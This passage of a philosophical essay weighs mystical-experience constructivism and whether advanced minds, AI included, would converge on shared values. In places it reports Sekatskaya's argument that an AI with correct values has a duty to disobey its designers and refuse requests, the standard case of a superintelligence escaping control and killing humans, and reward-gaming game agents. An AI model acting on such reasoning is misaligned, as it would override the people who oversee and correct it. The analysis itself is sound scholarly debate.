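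Forman's examples of surprised practitioners are weaker. While following a path based on Advaita, he felt a series of bands or tubes at the back of his neck fall silent one by one, though he had never heard or read of such a thing. A practitioner of Transcendental Meditation felt finger-like sensations on top of her head open like petals. Both are bodily sensations, but Forman restricts his discussion to experiences that people do not describe in sensory terms. The petals may also have been familiar to her, since yogic tradition places a thousand-petalled lotus at the crown of the head and she could easily have come across the image.

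Surprise is also poor evidence about where an experience comes from. People are often astonished by their dreams, although their own memories supply most of the material. A constructivist would have more trouble explaining an experience whose content appears nowhere in the person's culture, but it would be hard to establish that the content was absent. Still, if even a few of Forman's reports are accurate, they count against strong constructivism, because something other than doctrine must have contributed to the experience, as moderate constructivists already accept.

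Heretics seem to pose a similar problem. If an orthodox upbringing fully determined a mystic's experience, the experience should make the mystic more orthodox, yet the Church condemned statements by Eckhart. Stoeber (1992), in *Constructivist Epistemologies of Mysticism*, considers the constructivist's answer that heresy too has causes in a mystic's psychology and surroundings. Eckhart might have been arrogant, for instance, or have read too much unorthodox theology. Stoeber accepts that such things play a part in some cases, but given Eckhart's moral teaching and Dominican education, he thinks it more likely that something in the experiences themselves led Eckhart away from orthodoxy. This is plausible, but plenty of theologians have become heretics without any mystical experience, so a heretical mystic is not very surprising on either view.

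The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that mystics sometimes change the meaning of their own scriptures. Kabbalists took *mitzvah*, the Hebrew for "commandment", to mean "joining" with God. Shankara, Ramanuja and Madhva read the same Hindu texts but gave three different accounts of how the self relates to Brahman, ranging from identity to strict separation. If different mystical experiences led the three to these readings, the texts did not determine the experiences as completely as strong constructivists suppose. But this explanation would also count against Stace's view, since it requires that the three had different experiences.

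### Forgetting one's concepts

Many mystics practise techniques meant to weaken the influence of their concepts. Eckhart's "forgetting" is one, and the Zen teacher Rosen Takashina tells his listeners to cut off discriminating thoughts at the root. Forman therefore thinks that Katz has the Manet example backwards, and that a mystic is more like a painter who puts aside what he knows about Gothic arches and looks.

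Forman supports this with an experiment on vision. Psychologists mounted a tiny projector on a contact lens so that an image stayed on the same part of the retina however the eye moved. The viewer soon tended to stop seeing the image. Constant repetition can thus remove a stimulus from awareness while it is still there, and Forman believes mystics can forget in a similar way on a much larger scale.

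Katz replies that yoga reconditions the mind rather than unconditioning it, replacing ordinary habits of thought with those of a yogic tradition. Both descriptions fit a monk who has spent twenty years learning to empty his mind in a monastery that also taught him what emptiness means. Comparing people who learned the same technique with different doctrines, or with none, would help show which description is right.

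*Are Mystical Experiences Universal or Constructed?* proposes that both sides are right about different stages. Each tradition trains attention in its own way, and the training then frees the meditator from habitual thinking and gives access to processes that all human brains share. In support, the article cites reviews of brain recordings in which meditators from different schools show stronger alpha and theta waves, the slower rhythms associated with calm. But it also notes that theta waves are typical of REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams. Two sleepers can have similar brain waves and quite different dreams, so we cannot tell from these recordings whether two meditators had the same experience.

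If the techniques only loosen a mystic's concepts, they are a problem only for strong constructivism. They would also refute moderate constructivism if they removed every concept, but that argument depends on pure consciousness events, so the doubts about those events apply to it too.

William Wainwright, a philosopher of religion, has a simpler objection. Two people walking down a street see a dog. One sees Jones's pet Fido and the other sees a stray mutt, yet in an important sense they have the same experience, that of seeing that dog at that time. This shows that people with different concepts can have a common experience, which strong constructivists deny. Moderate constructivists can agree, since they never claimed that the concepts supply the dog. But the example doesn't show that mystics have a common experience. We know the two walkers are looking at one dog because we can see it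 too, but nobody has such an independent view of what two mystics encounter. The walkers' experiences may also have little in common besides the dog. If one is fond of Fido and the other is afraid of strays, the encounter will feel quite different to each.

### Attribution theory

Stace and Forman assume that some experiences are mystical in themselves. In 1985 the philosopher of religion Wayne Proudfoot denied this, arguing that no experience is religious or mystical until the person who has it, or a group, labels it so. His position is now known as attribution theory. He treated ineffability the same way, arguing that when mystics call something ineffable, they are making a rule that no words may apply to it, which protects its mystery. The obvious reply is that people with no mystery to protect also find it impossible to describe the taste of coffee to someone who has never had any.

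Ann Taves, a scholar of religion, also rejects constructivism. Katz holds that a mystic's culture forms the experience from the start, whereas Taves thinks that people reach a religious meaning in stages. An event first strikes them as special, and later, depending on their circumstances, they may decide that it was religious. Suppose two climbers both feel an unseen companion beside them near a summit. One concludes that it was an angel, and the other attributes it to the altitude. Taves would compare what the climbers felt separately from how they explained it. *The Psychology of Mysticism* (Chen, 2026) describes how Taves and Michael Barlev have built this separation of features from appraisals into interviews, in response to criticism that older questionnaires mix up what an experience was like, how pleasant it was and what it meant.

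The philosopher William Forgie supports part of this theory with an argument from ordinary perception. If you see one of two identical twins, you can't tell which one it is from what you see. Forgie argues that, similarly, nothing in an experience could show that its object was God and not something else that seemed just the same, so the identification must come from the person. Nelson Pike replies, also with examples from ordinary perception, that the identity of an object can be part of how the experience seems. Even if Forgie is right, his argument applies only to experiences in which a person identifies a particular object, and a person who reports an empty unity has not identified anything.

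Taves's account is an attractive explanation of why people with no religion report many of the same things as mystics. But it has a weak point at the first stage. Finding something special already involves appraising it, and a constructivist will ask where the person learned what counts as special. Brain research has not resolved the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one study that appears to support Taves, but it also cites evidence of patterns of brain activity found only in mystical experiences. These patterns may mean that some experiences are mystical whatever people call them.

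### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Neither Katz nor his opponents have persuaded the field. *Mysticism Reloaded* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Religions*, says the study of mysticism has been in turmoil for years. The *PRISM white paper* (2024), from Tampere University in Finland, reports a revival of interest over the past decade or so. It also names several obstacles, including the view that "mystical experience" has no fixed meaning and depends on who is defining it. It links this view to a hard reading of Katz. In an essay reprinted in 2020, Katz still wrote that it "seems irrefutable" that mystical experiences are conditioned and mediated. Moderate constructivists would say the same, and the claim does not rule out a common experience.

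Zhuo Job Chen, who worked with Hood on the study of Chinese monks and nuns, now rejects the idea that mystical experience has a common core to which each tradition adds its own beliefs. He proposes four overlapping forms of mysticism, which differ in how the self relates to reality. But he defines mysticism broadly enough to include shamanism and spirit visions, whereas Stace excluded visions. A broader definition covers experiences that have less in common, so Chen and Stace are partly answering different questions.

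Other researchers are still looking for what traditions share. *Cleaving to the Divine* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's November meeting, notes that most experimental research on advanced meditation relies on practices derived from Buddhism. It uses devekut, Katz's main example of difference, as a case study for developing models that cover several traditions. The recent work leaves room for culture to shape mystical experience and for traditions to have something in common, which is roughly what moderate constructivism allows.

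Both sides accept that scholars have only reports made afterwards, and better models will not change that. Most of the famous mystics are dead, and even a mystic in a laboratory often has to describe the experience from memory, because in many of these states putting it into words would end it. Forman suggests interviewing living mystics and asking which of their ideas they had before the experience. Such interviews would tell scholars more than a medieval text can, provided that people remember when they first came across an idea.

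## The case that advanced minds will come to share values

Scholars of mysticism argue about experiences that people have already had, but most of the minds in the convergence claim do not exist yet, so anyone who makes the claim has to explain why those minds would come to agree. Some philosophers expect reason to lead every advanced mind to the same moral truths. Others expect agreement to come from a full understanding of suffering or from the need to cooperate, and still others extend trends they see in human history or machine learning. People often treat these as one argument, but they concern different minds and different values, and some do not explain why a mind would act on what it has learned.

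### Moral truth found by reason

The philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by observing that non-religious ethics is still very young. Nobody can yet tell whether people will come to agree about it as they do about mathematics, he wrote, but he thought it "not irrational to have high hopes". In *On What Matters* (2011) he tried to justify that hope by comparing three theories of what makes an act wrong. Kantians ask whether everyone could rationally will a principle that allows the act, contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject such a principle, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit revised each theory into the version he found most defensible, then argued that the same acts are wrong under all three. He concluded that their supporters are approaching the same view from different starting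 points.

If Parfit's argument works, the result is remarkable, but the agreement is between theories he had improved by his own standards, and many Kantians reject some of those standards. It therefore tells us little about whether actual Kantians and consequentialists would come to agree. A third volume, published in 2017, has better evidence of convergence between actual philosophers, though only three of them. Parfit reported there that he had settled his main disagreements about the nature of morality with Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard, whose views he had earlier attacked.

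Parfit predicts that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. If someone still disagreed, Parfit could always say that something had distorted their judgement, much as Stace could treat a mystic's report of an experience without unity as a borderline case. To test the prediction, we would need to identify distortion without looking at the person's conclusion, which is sometimes possible. For example, a judge who owns shares in one of the companies before the court is biased whichever way the verdict goes.

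Parfit also predicts agreement only in belief. He held that our reasons for acting do not depend on what we want, so everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who would not want to avoid it after any amount of reflection. A mind could therefore know what it had reason to do and still not do it.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that what we have reason to do is whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Following Bernard Williams, he takes a fully rational person to have no false beliefs, to have all the relevant true ones, and to deliberate correctly. He adds that correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, as scientists do with their theories. Williams thought that what people would want after deliberating depends on the desires they start with, but Smith thinks that all fully rational agents would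 want the same things done in the same circumstances. He also offers an explanation of why rational people would act on their judgements about what they have reason to do. If a woman believes that her fully rational self would want her to keep a promise, but she has no desire to keep it, her desires don't fit her own judgement, and she will acquire the desire if she is rational.

This is all the convergence claim needs, and it covers any mind that can deliberate, whatever its origin. However, Smith holds that moral reasons exist only if fully rational agents would agree, and he does not prove that they would. His evidence is that people who argue about moral questions tend to move closer to agreement. But people start out with similar desires, so this is weak evidence about a mind that starts with very different ones. A wish for coherence could plausibly lead someone who loves every breed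 of dog but one to love that breed too, but it is much harder to see how it could lead someone who has never cared about any animal to start.

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) uses an analogy with mathematics to suggest that starting points do not matter. A correct proof is correct whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial finds it. If moral truths are real in the same way, Sekatskaya thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to agree on them. She is right not to put it higher, because a proof has to start from axioms. Two mathematicians who adopt different axioms for infinite sets can both reason perfectly and still disagree about how many sizes of infinity there are between two given ones. Minds that reason equally well about morality could also disagree if they start from different premises.

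Sekatskaya also distinguishes recognising an obligation from being forced to meet it. Any free agent can break a moral law, unlike a physical one. And an AI that discovered the true values and wanted to follow them would have a duty to disobey designers who had got them wrong. People who hope for convergence because it would make AI safe may therefore find that an AI with the right values refuses to do what people ask.

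Experience also seems to connect intelligence with moral insight. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) argues against this intuition but first illustrates it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, which gave them a reason to oppose Hitler regardless of their intelligence. And two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

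Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, have a better argument for the connection. The standard case that AI could wipe out humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They think "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. But to escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

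They illustrate this with an imaginary AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. According to the standard case, the system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts them and should be avoided for that reason. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume the system could reach the first set of conclusions but not the second.

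Müller and Cannon are surely right that a mind capable of the first thoughts would be capable of the others. It is less clear that those thoughts would change its behaviour. Dung replies that a mind could understand them and still have no reason, given its present goal, to adopt a new one. Müller and Cannon doubt that a mind could have moral insight without being motivated by it, and they also ask whether an AI with no motivation at all would be a threat. Their argument gives good reason to expect advanced minds to examine their goals, but little reason to expect them all to settle on the same ones. They even suggest that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction is the best outcome, though it might not harm anyone to bring it about.

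### Insight into suffering

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that a mind cannot fully know what another's pain feels like and remain indifferent to it. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) argues that some sociopaths do well on intelligence tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care because their knowledge is incomplete. They know facts about the victim's pain without representing what it is like to be in it. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see somebody else touched. Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a far more powerful form of this ability, which would let it understand your feelings better than you do. It could not wantonly hurt you, because it would feel your pain as its own. It would also lack what he calls the "egocentric delusion", the sense that the world centres on oneself,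 which natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors to reproduce.

He goes further in an interview, Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), arguing that the badness of agony is part of the experience, so feeling agony is enough to know it is bad. An alien species might see our red as green, he argues, but it could not have evolved to find agony pleasant. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be made to maximise paperclips or to minimise them, and neither goal would be more correct, but he believes that a mind indifferent to suffering is missing a fact about the world.

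This is a serious argument, because pain is the best candidate for an experience that tells us something about value. Pearce believes that digital computers can never combine tiny bits of experience into a single mind. He thinks only quantum processes can do this, though he calls this a minority view and says that an experiment on the nervous system could settle it. If he is right, the most powerful digital AI could fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding the difference. The superintelligences in Pearce's original essay are our descendants, who have rewritten their genes. His argument is therefore a reason to expect convergence among minds that can suffer, but not among AI systems that can't.

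Even a mind with feelings might not understand others as Pearce supposes. G. Gordon Worley III, commenting on Pearce's essay, objects that humans understand other people with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, and that a superintelligence could model others differently. Another commenter, algekalipso, answers that such a mind might well take over the world but would not count as "full-spectrum". This reply protects the argument by definition, much as *The Superwisdom Thesis* does.

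We also don't know what a mind would do about pain that it shares. A hospital visitor overwhelmed by the patients' distress may help them or leave. A superintelligence could escape the pain by switching off its ability to share it. Pearce could say that it would then be ignorant of something real, but this would deter only a mind that already valued knowledge more than its own comfort.

Even with full insight, minds might also disagree about suffering in important ways. Pearce is a negative utilitarian. He thinks preventing suffering is all that matters, with happiness at most a tie-breaker, so he would reject Omelas, Ursula Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness against suffering, could feel the child's misery and the citizens' joy just as fully and decide that the city should go on. Both would believe that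 suffering is bad. Humans might not like what follows from agreement on that belief, either. Pearce says that humans as they now are should be "reprogrammed or retired", and imagines a benevolent superintelligence turning each of us into a "blissful smart angel".

A related argument starts from knowledge of oneself. Most people assume that each person is a single subject, separate from all others and the same throughout life. The commenter Algekalipso calls this assumption Closed Individualism, considers it a mistake, and argues that a rational mind that had corrected it would aim at the wellbeing of all sentient beings. On this view, I care especially about tomorrow's toothache because it will be mine. If no deep fact makes it mine, I have no better reason to care about it than about yours. Many Buddhists argue similarly, and Zhu lists the belief that the self is neither the body nor the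 mind among the views mystics share.

Parfit reported in *Reasons and Persons* that this happened to him. When he stopped believing in such a deep fact, he became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people. But he also thought one could defend the bleaker conclusion that nobody has a reason for special concern about their own future. If I have no special reason to care about my toothache, I can treat our toothaches equally by caring more about yours or by caring less about mine. The argument removes a reason for selfishness, but it doesn't produce compassion by itself.

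Shaun Nichols and colleagues looked for the effect in *Death and the Self* (2018), which compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with several other groups. The monastics most firmly denied having a lasting self, yet they reported more fear of death than the others and were less willing to give up a little of their own life so that someone else could live longer. Defenders can reply that accepting a doctrine differs from realising it in meditation, and the study does not rule that out. But the results give reason to doubt that the belief alone leads to impartial compassion.

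### Shared problems of cooperation

Minds might also come to follow the same rules because they face the same problems, even if there are no moral facts behind those rules. Sekatskaya compares this to convergent evolution, in which sharks and dolphins separately developed streamlined bodies because both move through water. She suggests that any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without one tend to die out.

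Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, shows why cooperation can be stable. Suppose two agents each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, cheating earns more points whatever the other does. But suppose there is a probability *p* after each meeting that they will meet again, and that each responds to cheating by cheating at every later meeting. An agent who always cooperates can then expect 3 ÷ (1 − *p*) points in total, while one who cheats from the first meeting can expect 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more, whether the agents are humans, aliens or machines.

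It also shows when cooperation fails. Suppose one agent is so strong that it would still get 2.8 points a round after cooperation broke down. That agent does best to cooperate only if the probability of another meeting is at least about 0.91. If it would still get 3 points, it does best to cheat at any probability below 1. A superintelligence might be that strong relative to us. Sekatskaya therefore limits her prediction to societies in which cooperation still benefits everyone.

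On this account, therefore, the minds that converge are those that need one another and expect to keep meeting. They would act on their shared rules because it is in their interest. But the rules are means to an end, so minds could follow the same ones without sharing any final value. The problem can also have more than one solution. Every country needs its drivers to agree on a side of the road, but some have chosen the left and others the right.

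Sekatskaya recognizes that an AI able to rewrite itself might delete its moral sense once it no longer needed us. She answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. Most of us would refuse it, even for a reward, because we care about babies now. An AI that truly identified with humane values would refuse for the same reason. She thinks this will happen only if humans also give AI systems rights and stop controlling them by force. The thought experiment is persuasive, but it shows that minds tend to keep whatever values they have, so a machine that cared only about paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about babies.

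Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, applies the idea of shared norms to the whole of existence. This is an unexpected argument from the philosopher who gave the orthogonality thesis its usual formulation, but the two are compatible, as the steps show:

1. One or more very powerful beings probably exist, such as civilisations elsewhere in a vast universe, people running a simulation in which we live, superintelligences, or a god. Bostrom calls them the cosmic host.
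2. They may care about what happens in regions they do not control.
3. They may be able to influence those regions indirectly, for example by doing things that we want in their own territory if they predict that we will respect their wishes.
4. They may have norms in common.
5. We would have reason to respect those norms, out of prudence or for moral reasons, as a passenger might leave a train window open because everyone else in the compartment wants it open.
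6. A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what the norms are and why to follow them.

The argument depends on all six steps being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26 per cent. Bostrom writes "may" at most of these steps, and he presents the paper as an exploration rather than a full assessment.

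The fourth step matters most for convergence, and Bostrom describes several ways it could be true. Advanced beings might all develop the same preferences, perhaps because sufficiently enlightened individuals do, as some people have held. Societies with AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves might drift towards the same values. Almost all AI systems that don't turn out as their makers intended might even go wrong in the same direction, and so agree with one another but not with us. Or beings with quite different preferences might settle on common rules, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. In that last case, the cosmic norms could exist even if the convergence claim were false.

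Bostrom remarks that the limited convergence among human societies so far is not strong evidence against further convergence, because technology will change conditions so much. That is reasonable, but for the same reason, the agreement humans have already reached is not strong evidence for further convergence.

Bostrom expects superintelligences to comply with cosmic norms when it is prudent, but he thinks their compliance for moral reasons may depend on whether they already have moral motives. He also thinks the easiest minds to cooperate with are those whose goals need only limited resources. Most people would prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, and a mind with that attitude has little to gain by fighting for more. The content of the norms is much less clear. Bostrom asks whether each person, each civilisation or each joule of energy should have one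 vote in setting them, and says only that we should not impose whichever scheme we like best. Researchers have begun to ask language models what they think of such norms, but the models' answers do not come from the cosmic host.

### Trends in human values and in machine learning

The remaining arguments begin with convergence that seems to be happening already. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that human societies have been moving towards liberalism for centuries, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Aristotle saw capturing slaves in war as a kind of hunting, and every country has since made slavery illegal. Medieval courts could put people to death for stealing cabbages. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000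 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now.

Huemer thinks these changes are too orderly to be an accident. They have gone in the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every society, and changes on separate issues fit a single outlook. Genes cannot explain them, because the changes were too fast. No one thinks American segregation laws ended in the 1960s because racists had begun to have fewer children. Saying that culture changed does little to explain why it changed in that direction. Even if industry made slavery unprofitable, it would still be a coincidence that women gained the vote and torture lost support in the same period.

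Huemer's explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually discovered this. He compares this to science. Ancient Egyptians believed the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, while astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree that it formed from a cloud of gas and dust. He also thinks liberal values look like the result of overcoming bias, because both our genes and our cultures incline us to favour our own group.

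Huemer names nine issues on which attitudes have become more liberal. If each attitude had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, all nine would have become more liberal only once in 512 times. This is strong evidence against nine separate accidents, but it is no evidence against a single cause other than moral truth. Mass education, trade, or the influence of a few powerful countries could have moved all nine attitudes together. Huemer considers prosperity and replies that the wealthy aristocrats of the past were not at all liberal. That is a fair answer about individual wealth but not about the other causes, and Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the history fits better with there being no independent moral truths to discover. The trend has also been less steady recently. Huemer wrote that democracy seemed poised to take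 over the globe, but the research organisation Freedom House has recorded a worldwide decline in political rights and civil liberties every year since 2006. These two decades of decline do not cancel several centuries of liberalisation, but they make the final outcome less certain.

Of these arguments, Huemer's has the best evidence about action, because the societies he describes changed their laws as well as their opinions. His evidence about which minds converge is much narrower, since it all comes from humans. He holds that people know moral truths through reason, as they know mathematical ones, and if so, other reasoning minds might discover them too. But we can't tell from the trend whether that explanation is right or whether liberal values spread because humans are capable of sympathy. These values are also so general that liberals still disagree about abortion and about how much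 the rich owe the poor.

Machine-learning models encode words and images as patterns of numbers called representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality. They gave pairs of models the same items, listed the items each model placed closest to a given one, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely when the researchers compared captions with pictures, but the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot. One explanation they offer for convergence is that there are fewer ways to do many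 tasks well than to do one well, so more capable models have fewer options.

Later tests have supported part of the hypothesis. Rishi Jha and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), built a system that translates one text model's representations into another's without matched examples, which would be very hard if the two had little structure in common. But Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity partly just because they are larger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different models still tended to place the same items near each other.

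Even the full hypothesis concerns how models represent the world, not what they aim at. Two equally strong chess players may see a position in much the same way while each wants the other to lose. A shared picture of the world would support the convergence claim if seeing things accurately also changed what a mind wants, and a defender would need an argument like Smith's or Pearce's to show that it does.

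## The case that advanced minds will keep different values

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It challenges the view that seeing the world accurately will change what a mind wants. Bostrom (2012) introduces the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* by warning that humans are a poor sample of possible minds. The brains of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are nearly identical compared with everything else that could think, however different the two people seem. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

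Bostrom's thesis is only about instrumental intelligence, so it could be true even if there are moral truths. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, but Bostrom's point is only that such a man could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis therefore contradicts anyone who expects a machine to be good just because it is clever, but not Smith, whose prediction is about fully rational minds.

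### Armstrong's arguments

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a more careful version. A mind that wanted above all to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any mind that had it. Leaving such goals aside, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

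He starts with AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that would pursue any reward it was given about as well as anything could. No computer could run AIXI, but suppose something equally capable tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis for G has to say that this designer would fail, and that a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail too.

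Armstrong also describes a way to build such a machine. Engineers could take an oracle, which he uses to mean a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, and connect it to an ordinary AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the best one for G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. A believer in convergence might reply that a sufficiently advanced oracle would have good values of its own and refuse to answer. But every planner has to predict the results of actions, and it would be strange if engineers could never use that ability for the wrong goal.

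These arguments are about which minds can exist, whereas the convergence claim is about what minds would come to value. Armstrong therefore also considers the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. If so, he points out, designers who tried to build a machine with a goal G outside that set would fail, even if they foresaw the problem and tried everything they knew to prevent it. He also asks why machines that accidentally drifted from their designers' aims would end up with similar goals rather than different ones. Bostrom later suggested that nearly all AI systems might go wrong in the same direction. This is one possible answer, but it won't comfort believers in convergence, because the machines would share their values by mistake.

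A reader of an early draft of Armstrong's paper suggested that a mind may need to be good at philosophy to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that being good at philosophy may lead every mind to the same goal. Nobody understands philosophical ability well enough to rule this out, but nobody has explained how it would produce that goal either. Few people would believe the same claim about mathematical ability.

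### Knowing what is right and wanting something else

Müller and Cannon object that a mind able to escape human control would also be able to reflect on its goals. Dung accepts this but asks why the mind would then change them. In his example, a football player who wants his team to win has a reason to keep wanting that, since he might otherwise join the other side and make his old team more likely to lose. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason not to start caring about people, however well it understands ethics, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

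There are exceptions, and some favour convergence. Bostrom notes that an agent might miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it, so it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others check that it has this goal. If many agents needed partners, many might come to value promise-keeping for its own sake. An agent that no longer needed partners would not have this reason to change its goals.

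Humans seem to be a counterexample to Dung's argument, since we do revise our final goals. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This leaves out most of what people mean by their values. A banker who becomes a nurse because money no longer matters to her has changed something important, even though her biological drives are the same. Dung's better reply is that AI systems may differ from us, because many of them learn by reinforcement, in which a system gets better at earning a reward that somebody else has specified. Such systems can become very good at earning foolish rewards. Some that were supposed to play video games have learned to move in endless circles, collecting points. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with almost any reward.

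In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. They learn human values along with facts from the text they train on, and he argues that they need those values to think well. Real problems involve far too many possible actions and consequences for any computer to check, and values help a mind focus on the relevant ones. This is a good reason to think that an intelligent mind must have some values, but it doesn't tell us which, because minds with opposing values can both focus on what is relevant, as a poacher and a gamekeeper do when they read the same tracks.

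Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. If internalism is correct, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, then it seems that a superintelligence would have to care about them. Many philosophers accept parts of this argument. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. But Dung points out that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine tells us that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. An internalist will say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

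*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) quotes a different objection from Scott Aaronson, who says that if we accept the thesis in practice, we can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. I think we can, because education can improve people who already care about others but don't know how their actions affect them. But we can't assume it would have the same effect on a mind that never cared about others.

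### Agreement that may not last

Humans might converge on the same values even if the orthogonality thesis is true, since we start out so much alike, but Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt in *Convergence and Compromise* that we will. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it, which they call WAM-convergence. The motivation has to be a wish to do good, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would keep helping the poor in the same way after learning that something else was better does not have this motivation.

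They set this high standard because they think only a narrow range of possible futures would be nearly as good as the best. A narrow target can still be hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for flight. But people would have to agree on the target in some detail.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with very different outlooks can agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good because these things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a hedonist thinks a life goes well if it feels good, while a preference theorist thinks it goes well if people get what they want. Neither thinks health is good in itself, but both will pay for hospitals, because illness hurts and stops people from doing what they want.

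Suppose that ten units of resources are enough to make everyone healthy, and that the hedonist and the preference theorist have twelve to use. They will agree about ten of the twelve and look like allies. With a thousand units, they will still agree about ten but may disagree about the other 990, even though neither has changed their mind. The hedonist may want to create minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left, and the preference theorist may see little value in such lives. We would expect them to agree about health whether or not they had the same final values, so their agreement is little evidence that their values are the same (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

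People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church once defended polygamy, but the US government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 the church's president received a revelation that Mormons should give the practice up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They are presumably sincere, but their agreement with other Americans is not evidence that careful thought leads people to reject it.

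Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far. If two people start from the same spot and each walk ten metres, they will still be close together, whichever way they went. If they keep going for 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. On straight paths the gap grows in proportion to the distance, so it ends up about 16,000 times as large. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a model in which each walker wanders at random. The expected gap then grows with the square root of time, so walking 16,000 times as long makes it only about 127 times as large. In both versions, we can infer little about where the walkers will finish from how close together they are now.

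But both versions leave out any force that pulls the walkers together, and believers in convergence think there is one. If both walkers kept correcting their course towards the same destination, the gap between them would stop growing. The comparison is therefore a good answer to people who expect agreement in future because they see it now, but it doesn't answer Smith or Pearce, who argue that such a force exists.

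Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that the spread of liberal values, on which Huemer relies, is good evidence that values are converging on the truth. People with modern values will see history as progress towards them, just as everyone on a beach sees the setting sun's reflection pointing straight at them. They argue that the trend's other possible causes, such as trade, the victories of liberal countries and the needs of industrial economies, may not last once human labour has no economic value. They also cite a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev that found Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the past 40 years in their views on matters such as divorce and homosexuality. They have not checked the study, but if it is right, the recent trend is less orderly than Huemer's examples suggest.

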